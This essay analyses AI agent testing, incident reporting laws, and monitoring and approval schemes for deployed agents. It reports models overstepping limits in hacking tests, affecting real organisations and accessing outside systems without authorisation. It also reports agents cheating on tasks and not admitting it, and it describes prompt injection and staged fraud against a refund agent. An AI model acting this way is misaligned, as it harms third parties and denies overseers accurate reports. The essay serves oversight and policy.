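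Errors also compound. Suppose an agent gets 99.9 percent of its steps right and each step is independent. Its chance of completing *n* steps without a mistake is 0.999ⁿ, which is 37 percent for 1,000 steps and 5 percent for 3,000. To complete 3,000 steps without a mistake nine times out of ten, it could average only about one mistake in every 28,000 steps.

Real agents do better than this because they notice and repair many of their mistakes. But one mistake can also cause others. An agent that opens the wrong file at step 40 may spend the next thousand steps working carefully on it, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. So a tester can't assume that the error rate on short tasks holds for long ones.

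Long runs are also expensive to repeat. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. If each run lasts 30 hours, that is 90,000 hours, or more than ten years of agent time. The tester can run many copies at once, but someone still has to pay for every run and check what the agent did.

Connecting an agent to real systems makes a test more realistic, but the agent can also do real damage. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did then, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the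 UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer allows internet access by default.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

### What METR's time horizons measure

METR is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of the most advanced agents. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the 50 percent time horizon. To calculate it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. The model usually succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer. Its time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time.

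In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure in March 2025 was about one hour.

METR's figure of 27 hours is how long a person would need to do the work, while Zhang's remark that agents can run for 20 or 30 hours is about how long the agent itself keeps going. An agent might do 27 hours of human work in one hour, so METR's result doesn't show whether Zhang's number is right. It does support his complaint that evaluation methods are falling behind.

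METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Without an upper limit, a developer can't rely on the argument that its model is too weak to be dangerous. METR still judged, partly from other information from Anthropic, that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

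Harder tasks would help, but someone has to time people doing them. Two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. If time horizons keep doubling at the present rate, those of the best models will pass 32 hours within a few months.

The exact figures are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for possible errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With an error that large, the true value of the 27-hour figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

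In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that, across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Beyond half an hour, the difficulty climbs steadily. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

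Ramez Naam makes a more basic criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares extrapolations from METR's time horizon measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, since METR did not measure these horizons itself. But METR found that models are weaker where success is hard to check. When it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

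Even a perfectly measured time horizon would leave out much of what a safety regulator needs to know, because it reflects how often a model succeeds, not what the model does when it fails. A model that gives up on half its tasks is much safer than one that fails by deleting other people's files.

### What METR made of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a much fuller attempt to show that models are safe. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, its 186 pages cover misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic argued that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend.

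In October, METR's reviewers said their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of its safeguards or training. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

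That is fairly reassuring about the models of July 2026, but much less so about their successors. The review came out about three months after the date Anthropic's claim covered, and at the pace METR reports, time horizons grow by about 80 percent in three months. This is a good argument for Tabassi's continuous evidence, because a certificate based on a model's weakness would need constant renewal.

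METR's reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing from the review, and METR says its conclusions did not change. But some examples that Anthropic left out of the public report made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers without METR's access could not have discovered this.

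Redaction was a bigger problem in November, when METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Companies have real secrets to protect, but outsiders had to take METR's word for much of the result on an important subject. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

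Even with better access, testers would lack settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, as the researcher Ajeya Cotra points out. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training improved a model's behaviour or just taught it to do well on those benchmarks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) therefore worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety claims before the science can support it.

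### How often agents cheat

Reward hacking is when an agent gets credit for a task by a shortcut that defeats the purpose, for example by tampering with the program that scores it. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* published cheating rates for 20 models. Each figure is the average share of runs in which the agent cheated, across 25 scenarios. The results ranged from 0.8 to 62.8 percent:

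| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so they stay out of training data, which makes its results more believable than scores on a public benchmark. Results for Google's models varied so widely that a customer who had tested one would have learned little about the others.

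OpenAI's two best models, with cheating rates of 0.8 and 1.1 percent, may not really differ, but the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is far too big to be luck. Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, so each model had at least 125 runs. If a model never cheated in 125 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 2.4 percent by the rule of three. Repeats of the same scenario are also less informative than new scenarios.

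In July, AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. The low rates at the top of Gray Swan's list might mean that developers have made progress since then, but the two tests used different tasks, so their results can't confirm this.

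A deleted cache file matters because, in the words of Cawley's title, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026). That inference is reasonable, but Gray Swan measured only how agents behave on ordinary tasks. Learning whether the same agents also cheat when a mistake could cut off a city's electricity would require evidence from real use, preferably about near misses.

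### Why incident reports are hard to compare

Incident reporting means submitting accounts of failures and harms to an authority or a shared database. Finlay said on the panel that such reports are still hard to compare without common standards.

AISI's test of Mythos 5 shows what she means. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, including damage to property or a violation of people's rights. If harm was only plausible, it calls the event a hazard. The test would probably count as an incident, since the model's actions affected real people and organisations. Under California's law on frontier models, a "critical safety incident" mostly requires death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. The term also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only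 if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nothing Anthropic has described about the test clearly meets that definition.

So the same event adds one to the OECD's total and probably nothing to California's. A third database might count each of the nine runs separately. Differences between the totals would reflect the databases' different definitions.

Countries have long shared definitions of an aviation accident and a serious incident, and airlines must report both. Airlines also record how many flights they make, so investigators can calculate accidents per flight. Most uses of AI have no comparable count. If reports of misbehaving agents double in a year, agents may have become more dangerous, or people may be using twice as many. Finlay saw some progress on usage data, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

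Aviation also collects reports of accidents that almost happened. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they were free to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but it had no system for warning TWA's.

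The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally imposes no penalty, unless the case involves a crime or an accident. The system has received more than two million reports.

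AI has nothing comparable. The AI Incident Database, which Finlay's Partnership on AI launched in 2020 and a separate non-profit now runs, depends mainly on news stories. So does the OECD's monitor, which uses software to scan the news. Both are useful records of public failures, such as deepfake scams and chatbots that give dangerous advice, but they are much worse at recording near misses inside a bank or an AI laboratory, because journalists don't usually hear about them.

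In February 2026 the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, called "coordinated transparency and incident reporting" the most important safety infrastructure to build for frontier AI. The OECD is working on a common reporting framework that could eventually lead to an international response centre, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). The framework would address Finlay's complaint directly, but a common format doesn't by itself make companies report incidents.

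### What three American states require

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If people are in imminent danger, developers must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The law applies mainly to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. The law protects employees who report serious risks, and violations can bring fines of up to $1 million each.

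New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. Developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state has already opened registration for the companies the act covers.

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, which takes effect on the same day as New York's. It goes further by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. No other state had required this, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits may matter more than the fines, since a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company above the threshold in California and New York.

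Requiring companies to publish a framework has little effect if the framework is weak. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, has accused Anthropic of creating a "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its own safety policy and has no binding rules on how the company uses its models internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also said the company had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed. He and Calvin may both be right, since a company can support a strict law and still write a lenient framework under the weaker one.

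Deadlines have a different weakness, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a hacking test, because a configuration error had left the model connected to the internet. Anthropic did not find out until August. Its July search of about 141,000 records of test runs had found three other incidents but missed a set of records that included the January one, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

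The January incident might not have been serious enough to report under SB 53. But the delay shows that a 15-day deadline that starts at discovery can expire more than seven months after the event. Such a deadline also rewards a company for not looking for incidents, so a reporting law needs to require monitoring too.

The three states acted without waiting for a disaster, but their laws, like the labelling rules, don't stop a developer from releasing a model. The state laws may not last if Congress passes the draft Senate bill.

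### Singapore's plan to accredit testers

Illinois will need auditors who know how to examine a frontier developer, and so far there are few. Singapore is starting instead with the people who test AI products for ordinary businesses. In her speech three days before the panel, Teo announced a programme to accredit private testers. She said the government wants companies that use AI to have it properly tested, but they naturally ask, "who can I trust as a tester?"

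Accreditation normally means that an official body checks a laboratory's methods, staff and independence, but not each product the laboratory tests. A hospital buying an AI system to summarise patients' notes could hire an accredited tester instead of judging the seller's claims itself. Singapore could also withdraw accreditation from testers that are too lenient with clients, which matters because testers usually depend on fees from the companies they examine.

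A competent tester can still use a poor test. If the evidence behind current methods is as thin as Tabassi says, accreditation may give official approval to weak results. Teo seems aware of this risk. In February she said that badly targeted requirements could give citizens "a false promise" of protection, though she thought it more practical to start with imperfect tools and improve them than to have none.

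Testing probably works for narrow questions. A tester can check whether a hospital's system names medicines that don't exist or reveals one patient's details to another, and can repeat the test after each update. Nobody can yet test whether a frontier model will never cause a catastrophe, so Singapore would be wise to keep its accredited testers from claiming that a model never will.

### Lawsuits and privacy

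Companies have a reason to keep incidents quiet because a victim's lawyer could use a detailed report of what went wrong against them. Company lawyers may therefore advise employees to write down as little as possible, so a strict reporting law could leave everyone with less information.

Digital Watch lists one possible compromise from the New Delhi discussion, a system that shields companies from legal or commercial penalties while they share near misses. This is easy to justify when there is no victim to compensate. It would be a bad policy after real harm, because a company could avoid paying compensation by filing a report.

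American aviation law handles those cases better. Nobody may use the accident investigation board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but victims can still sue and prove their case from the underlying facts. Legislators could protect AI incident reports in the same way without protecting the conduct they describe. California already exempts developers' reports from its public records law. This makes reporting less frightening, but other companies may not learn enough to avoid the same mistake unless the state passes on the lessons.

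The fear of lawsuits may be exaggerated. Anthropic published all four of its hacking incidents and notified the affected parties. But it is a rich company with a reputation for openness to protect, and a small firm might decide differently.

The privacy objection is harder to answer. People tell AI systems about their illnesses, marriages and debts. Monitoring requires the company to keep some of these conversations and let software or staff examine them. They can then leak, and a court can order the company to hand them over.

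Companies can reduce the intrusion by searching in stages. After missing the January incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records. Software first picked out 9.2 million records, or about 2 percent, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. These were mostly records of tests and training, so the search did not threaten customers' privacy. But a company could search customers' data the same way and have people read only the few cases that look dangerous.

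The company can also collect less data. To investigate an agent that has broken into a computer, the company mostly needs to know which systems the agent contacted, what commands it ran and whose account it used. It rarely needs the user's private conversations, such as one about a divorce. If agents can spend money or run code on other people's systems, it seems reasonable to keep a log of their actions for a few months, but not to keep every private conversation indefinitely. The company has much less reason to keep anything from a chatbot that can only talk.

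## Deciding how closely to monitor an AI agent

A company can log everything a thousand agents do, but it can't pay someone to watch each one, so it has to decide which agents to watch closely and which actions to hold until a person approves them. According to Computer Weekly, Finlay suggested starting by asking what is at stake in the task, whether the agent's actions are reversible, and what access or permissions the agent has.

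It makes sense to ask these questions about each action, because one agent can do both trivial and dangerous things. An agent that arranges meetings may also be able to email customers. Someone can fix a meeting scheduled for the wrong day in a minute, but nobody can take back an email that has told a customer about a secret merger.

### The Partnership on AI's report

Finlay was drawing on her own organisation's work. The same factors appear in Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from 11 September 2025. Its 13 authors include employees of OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub as well as academics and think-tank researchers. According to Partnership on AI's *Agents of Change*, the wider project on monitoring agents received a seed grant from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where one of the 13 authors works.

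The report argues that companies should catch an AI agent's failures while it is still running, because by the time anyone notices a mistake, the agent may already have sent the money. It defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent's behaviour as it happens, flags anything unusual, and either stops the agent or alerts a person.

How closely to monitor an agent depends on the three factors. Stakes are high if the agent can see sensitive financial data, change critical code or write something that makes the company legally liable. They are low if it summarises documents or schedules meetings. The report classifies payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible, and work in a test environment as reversible.

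The third factor is the agent's affordances, or what its design enables it to do. These include choosing and combining tools, remembering earlier sessions and making long plans, so the term is broader than the access and permissions that Finlay mentioned in Singapore. For example, two agents might have permission to use the same customer database, but one follows a fixed script and forgets each conversation, while the other picks its own tools and keeps notes for months. The second needs closer monitoring, partly because a false note it made in January could still mislead it in March.

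No single check catches every kind of failure, so the paper recommends checks before an action, during it and across several steps. Before an agent pays a refund, for example, software can confirm that the order exists and that the amount is within the limit. During the payment, it can stop an agent that keeps retrying after an error. A check across steps would detect that an agent with one complaint to resolve has started opening other customers' accounts, even if it has permission to open each of them.

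The Partnership on AI also cites safety-critical industries as evidence that detecting failures early reduces harm. Car engineers grade a hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the dangerous situation arises and whether the driver could still avoid the accident. The Partnership's three factors leave out frequency, which matters a lot for agents. A mistake that costs €5 is trivial once, but an agent that repeats it 100,000 times loses €500,000.

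### Singapore's framework

IMDA, the agency that hosted the summit, published version 1.5 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) on 20 May, the summit's first day. The original had come out in January, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. On 5 June, IMDA reissued the framework with an added case study from the drug company MSD but kept the same version number.

The framework is voluntary guidance. It sets out what organisations "should consider", and a company that ignores the advice faces no penalty under it.

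IMDA cites the Partnership on AI's report for examples of when to involve a person, so the similarities between the two schemes are not independent evidence for either. The organisations are also in contact. In *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo*, Teo (2026) told the audience at a Partnership on AI event in February 2026 that nobody had been talking about agents even 12 months earlier.

In "Assess and bound the risks upfront", one of the framework's four parts, IMDA asks how much damage a mistake could do and how likely a mistake is. The damage depends on whether the agent's actions can be reversed, whether it can access sensitive data and what range of actions it can take. A mistake is more likely when the agent has more autonomy, a more complex task or more exposure to outside systems. The company should then give the agent only the tools it needs and record who is responsible for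 it in a central list, a private version of the register that Zhang proposed. IMDA prefers limits enforced by software, such as blocking a tool, to written instructions, which an agent may ignore.

"Make humans meaningfully accountable" covers who is responsible for what, inside the company and among its suppliers. IMDA wants a person to approve actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual for the agent. The approval request should be short and make the risk clear. If nobody is available to answer, the software should block the action.

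"Implement technical controls and processes" covers testing, gradual release and monitoring. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, but a serious one should pause the agent until someone reviews it. The remaining part, "Enable end-user responsibility", advises companies to tell people when they are dealing with an agent and whom to contact if it goes wrong. Employees also need to stay skilled enough to do the work themselves if the agent fails.

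Version 1.5 reflects comments from more than 60 companies. It adds the risks of several agents working together, such as one agent offering refunds to close complaints while another blocks those refunds to protect revenue. It lists agents from outside suppliers as a new risk factor and recommends a new review when a company changes an agent's model or tools. Where people approve an agent's actions, it suggests measuring how often they overrule the agent and how quickly they respond.

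### How three organisations supervise their agents

IMDA's case studies describe what organisations already do. Dayos, a software company with headquarters in Singapore, replaced its IT help-desk system with an agent that reads every request from employees. It first scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores sorted the requests into three groups:

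- **Password resets, access requests and status questions (60 percent).** The agent deals with these itself, once the employee who asked has confirmed its proposal. A reviewer audits a sample of them biweekly.
- **Failed connections and accounting corrections (30 percent).** The agent finds the probable cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve.
- **Security changes and new software releases (10 percent).** The agent doesn't touch these.

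Most of this is sensible, but Dayos counts password resets as fully reversible, which is true only if the right person asked. A thief posing as an employee could use the new password to copy files within minutes, and another reset wouldn't undo that. Asking for confirmation doesn't help, because the thief would be the one confirming. The case study reports that Dayos saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, but not how often the agent mishandled requests.

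CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, reads files without asking. It needs an engineer's approval to edit them, and that approval lasts for one session. Approval to run a command can be permanent. For complicated commands, CodeBuddy shows a plain-language explanation, for example that the command will make a compressed backup of a database and leave the original unchanged.

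CodeBuddy can also ask again about a command that the engineer has already approved. For example, an engineer might permanently allow it to download some documentation. If a later command begins with the same download but also writes an unexpected file, the software can treat it as suspicious and require fresh approval. This spares engineers from answering the same question repeatedly, but it depends on the software recognising what is suspicious. Letting an agent read anything is also safe only while it can't send what it reads to someone else.

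GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, limited the damage its coding agents could do. In October 2025 it gave two agents only to its own employees, for less critical systems, and blocked connections to outside tools. It built central logging and tested its defences before it began extending the agents to other agencies, with outside contractors to follow. GovTech also found that constant requests for approval were tiring, so it let users run agents in a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer that limits how far a mistake can spread, so the agents can carry out some commands without asking.

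### A customer-service agent under both schemes

Suppose an online shop has 10,000 customer conversations a day and wants an agent to draft replies, issue small refunds and delete accounts on request. On the Partnership on AI's scale, drafting replies is low-stakes. Refunds and deletions are irreversible because a refund moves money and a deletion destroys data. The shop can limit the agent's affordances by giving it a fixed set of tools and no memory between conversations.

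The agent's instructions arrive mixed with messages from strangers, a risk that IMDA covers in its questions about likelihood. A customer could write text that the agent mistakes for an instruction from the shop, which is called prompt injection. Stability Solutions, another company in IMDA's case studies, has employees vet outsiders' messages before they reach its public agent. A shop with 10,000 conversations a day could hardly afford to do this, so it should assume that some attacks will get through.

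Read literally, both schemes are too strict for this job. IMDA's examples of irreversible actions that need approval include sending messages and making payments, so an employee would have to approve every reply and every €5 refund. The agent would then save very little work. But elsewhere IMDA describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount, and the Partnership on AI weighs reversibility together with the stakes. A reasonable division for the shop would be:

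| Action | Main concern | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply | A bad draft does no harm until someone sends it | Runs freely |
| Look up the customer's order | Personal data | Runs automatically, logged |
| Send a routine reply | Nobody can recall it, but little is at stake | Runs automatically after the pilot, logged |
| Refund up to €20 | Hard to recover, but small | Runs automatically, logged, with a daily cap |
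| Refund more than €20 | A larger loss | An employee approves |
| Accept blame or promise compensation | Legal liability | An employee approves |
| Delete an account | Permanent loss of data | An employee approves, then a 14-day delay |

The 14-day delay before deletion may be more useful than the approval. The account is inactive during that time, but the shop still has the data, so a customer who never asked to leave can get everything back. The agent should also have no deletion tool, only a way to put a request in an employee's queue.

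Finlay advised companies to begin with lower-risk pilots before moving on to riskier work and to several agents acting together. For the first month, the shop could have the agent draft replies for employees to send, and count how often employees have to correct a draft. Next it could let the agent issue small refunds on one range of products to logged-in customers, and last, handle requests to delete accounts.

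The shop should keep the daily cap after the pilot ends, even if the pilot goes well. If 3,000 drafts contain no serious mistake, the rule of three puts the error rate below about one in 1,000, which would still allow up to ten serious mistakes in a day of 10,000 conversations. Fraudsters may also stay away until they learn that the agent pays refunds by itself.

### What monitoring costs

The Partnership on AI acknowledges in its report that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents. In July 2026, Srikumar, the report's lead author, and Nguyen argued in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that regulators are relying on monitoring systems that mostly don't exist yet. A bank that used agents to sign up clients would find it impractical to store and process every reasoning step and tool call. Other companies would also hold much of the information without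 sharing it.

The need for monitoring is growing because agents do more than they used to. Srikumar and Nguyen report that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for taking action, such as editing files or moving money, rose from 27 to 65 percent of the tools agents use. In March 2026, an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

Using a second language model to judge every step costs more than running the agent itself, according to *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026). The paper tested much cheaper monitors that track signals such as the tools an agent calls, how long each step takes and the model's confidence in its words. These monitors learned the pattern of healthy runs and raised an alarm when a run departed from it. In 2,823 runs, the best monitor caught 71 percent of failures with a false-alarm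 budget of 5 percent. The tests used small models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all far behind today's best, so the figures may not hold for current agents.

Even with a 5 percent rate of false alarms, most alerts would be false because most conversations are fine. If 100 of the shop's 10,000 daily conversations go wrong, such a monitor would catch 71 of them and also flag 495 of the 9,900 good ones. Only one alert in eight would be real. At three minutes each, the 566 alerts would take 28 hours a day to review, enough work for four employees, and the monitor would still miss 29 failures.

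Srikumar and Nguyen describe security teams that already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss the important ones. They cite a burnout rate of 71 percent among security analysts.

They propose spending the money where the risk is, which is also the purpose of Finlay's questions. If the shop sends staff alerts only for the 1,000 conversations a day that involve a refund or an account, and the failure rate is the same in those, the alerts fall to about 57 a day. Staff could check these in less than three hours. The shop would miss more bad replies, but it could check a sample of the other conversations each week.

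Developers can divide automated monitoring in a similar way. Anthropic checks its models' output for rule violations with software that once added 23 percent to its computing costs. The company cut that to about 1 percent by running a light check on everything and the expensive one only on output that looked risky, according to Srikumar and Nguyen. This is good evidence that cost need not rule out monitoring, although a shop doesn't have Anthropic's engineers.

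Srikumar and Nguyen also recommend sampling, as network engineers do when they log one packet of data in every 1,000. Sampling would suit the shop's drafts, but irreversible actions such as deleting accounts need a complete log, because at that rate 999 of every 1,000 wrong deletions would go unrecorded.

Even if AI monitors were cheaper, the shop would still have to decide whether to trust them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that an agent watching another agent has the same weaknesses as the one it watches. A fixed rule, such as a €20 limit, avoids this problem but catches only what its author foresaw. The shop should use fixed rules for money and deletions, where it knows what it wants to prevent, and AI monitors for failures that are harder to define, such as a cruel reply to a grieving customer.

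### People who approve what they do not read

When OpenAI launched an agent in ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because the agent would ask before doing anything consequential. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, consider such promises misleading. They argue that a person can supervise an agent only if they know enough about how it fails, can see clearly what it is doing, have real control over it, and have time to step in. Many products give users little more than a pause button.

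One example is Magentic-One, a system of five agents. Researchers asked it which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to find the answer, and the log was 7,230 words long. Reading it would take about half an hour, probably longer than looking up the answer.

Checking only the result is quicker, but it can miss a serious mistake. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group when it should have averaged the results for every fly. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's test. The team discovered the shortcut only by looking at how the agent had worked. An employee who sees only the amount of a proposed refund could approve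 a lucky guess in the same way.

Human review can become less careful as an agent improves, because few people read a proposal closely after 500 good ones in a row. IMDA calls this tendency to over-trust a reliable machine "automation bias". Its measures of how quickly reviewers decide and how often they overrule the agent are meant to detect it.

These measurements are useful but ambiguous, since a low rate of overruling could also mean that the agent is good. Suppose one request in 100 is bad. An employee who catches every bad request would still find none in 13 percent of batches of 200, and in those batches would look the same as someone who approves everything. The shop could learn more by planting false requests and counting how many its staff catch. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags.

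If approval fails, the employee may get the blame for a system that other people designed. Passi and Singh call this person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. They want developers to let users click on part of a result and see the steps behind it. They also want the companies that use agents to give reviewers time, training and the authority to stop the work.

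These are good proposals, and they require a company to ask for fewer approvals so that its staff can examine each one. At the shop, a person would review account deletions and large refunds, while fixed limits would control small refunds. A companion report to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) likewise lists human oversight as only one of ten principles for managing agents. The others include giving an agent as little access as possible and making sure someone can interrupt it.

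### Harmless steps that add up

A thief could steal from one of the shop's customers through requests that are each routine and below the approval limit. The thief tells the agent that the customer's email address has changed, asks for a new password at the new address, and requests an €18 refund to a different card. Someone who found a wording that always worked could also claim 5,000 such refunds overnight and take €90,000. A daily cap of €2,000 would stop this after 111 refunds, but it wouldn't prevent the single €18 theft.

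The shop can deal with the theft by judging the conversation as a whole. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* suggests alarm thresholds that account for the risk built up during a session and whether an action is reversible. A change of email address might add two points to a running score, and a new card another two. An employee would then review any refund requested when the score was above three. Honest customers who had just moved to a new bank would sometimes have to wait, which seems acceptable.

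The timing of a check matters as much as its quality. *Agent System Operations* (2026) describes a system that monitored agents at intervals, located the step that had gone wrong and repaired the damage. The failures it could not repair were those in which the agent had done something irreversible before the next check. Such actions have to be checked before the agent takes them, because even a perfect check afterwards would be too late.

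Some critics would rather restrict agents than monitor them, for instance by keeping them in sandboxes. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that restrictions work only against failures that somebody predicted, and that monitoring is for the rest. Both points are right, but a small company should put restrictions first. A spending cap, for example, costs almost nothing and works even overnight, when nobody is reading alerts.

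Srikumar and Nguyen expect companies to build proper monitoring either now or after a "high-profile public failure" forces them to. Russell's unnamed chief executive made a similar forecast about governments, on a larger scale. Their forecast is probably too gloomy about a shop or a bank, which loses its own money when an agent pays the wrong person and so has a reason to follow voluntary advice. It is more convincing where an agent's mistakes would mostly hurt strangers, for example by breaking into their computers. Finlay's questions would show that such an agent is dangerous, but under voluntary guidance the company that profits from the agent still decides whether to run it.

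## Regular contact between regulators and companies, and common rules across countries

IMDA used comments from companies to revise its voluntary framework for AI agents four months after first publishing it. Karan Bhatia, Google's head of government affairs, wants governments to deal with AI in a similar way. He told the Singapore panel that AI moves "far too fast for traditional methods of governance", according to Computer Weekly. He wanted officials and companies to share intelligence on threats constantly and to keep revising their ideas of what the rules could be.

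The EU's AI Act illustrates the problem he describes. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Lawmakers had to add the duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations, and they adopted the Act in 2024. In the summer of 2026 the EU postponed the rules on high-risk uses by 16 months, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). At the pace METR reported in November, time horizons would grow about a thousandfold in the three years it can take to pass such a law.

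But a law doesn't have to settle every detail. American drug reviewers still use powers that Congress gave them in 1962 to judge treatments nobody had imagined then. Governments can also act fast when they want to. The Trump administration took Fable 5 off the market with a single letter. Bhatia's argument is strong against writing technical detail into statutes, but much weaker against giving a regulator lasting powers and letting it update the details.

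### Self-policing, contact and licensing

Suppose a developer discovers that its new agent can break into banks' computers. Under self-regulation, the company would decide what to do. Under Bhatia's proposal, the company would tell officials at once, so they could warn the banks and discuss with the company whether the rules should change, but the company could still release the agent. Under licensing, it could not release the agent until a regulator approved it.

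The United States chose something close to self-regulation in September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes a voluntary accord that President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed at the White House. The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a committee of each company's board review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned a board of about ten people to oversee it. According to the accord's text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

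Sundar Pichai, Bhatia's chief executive, was among the signers. This is consistent with what Bhatia said in Singapore, since a company can police itself and also talk to regulators.

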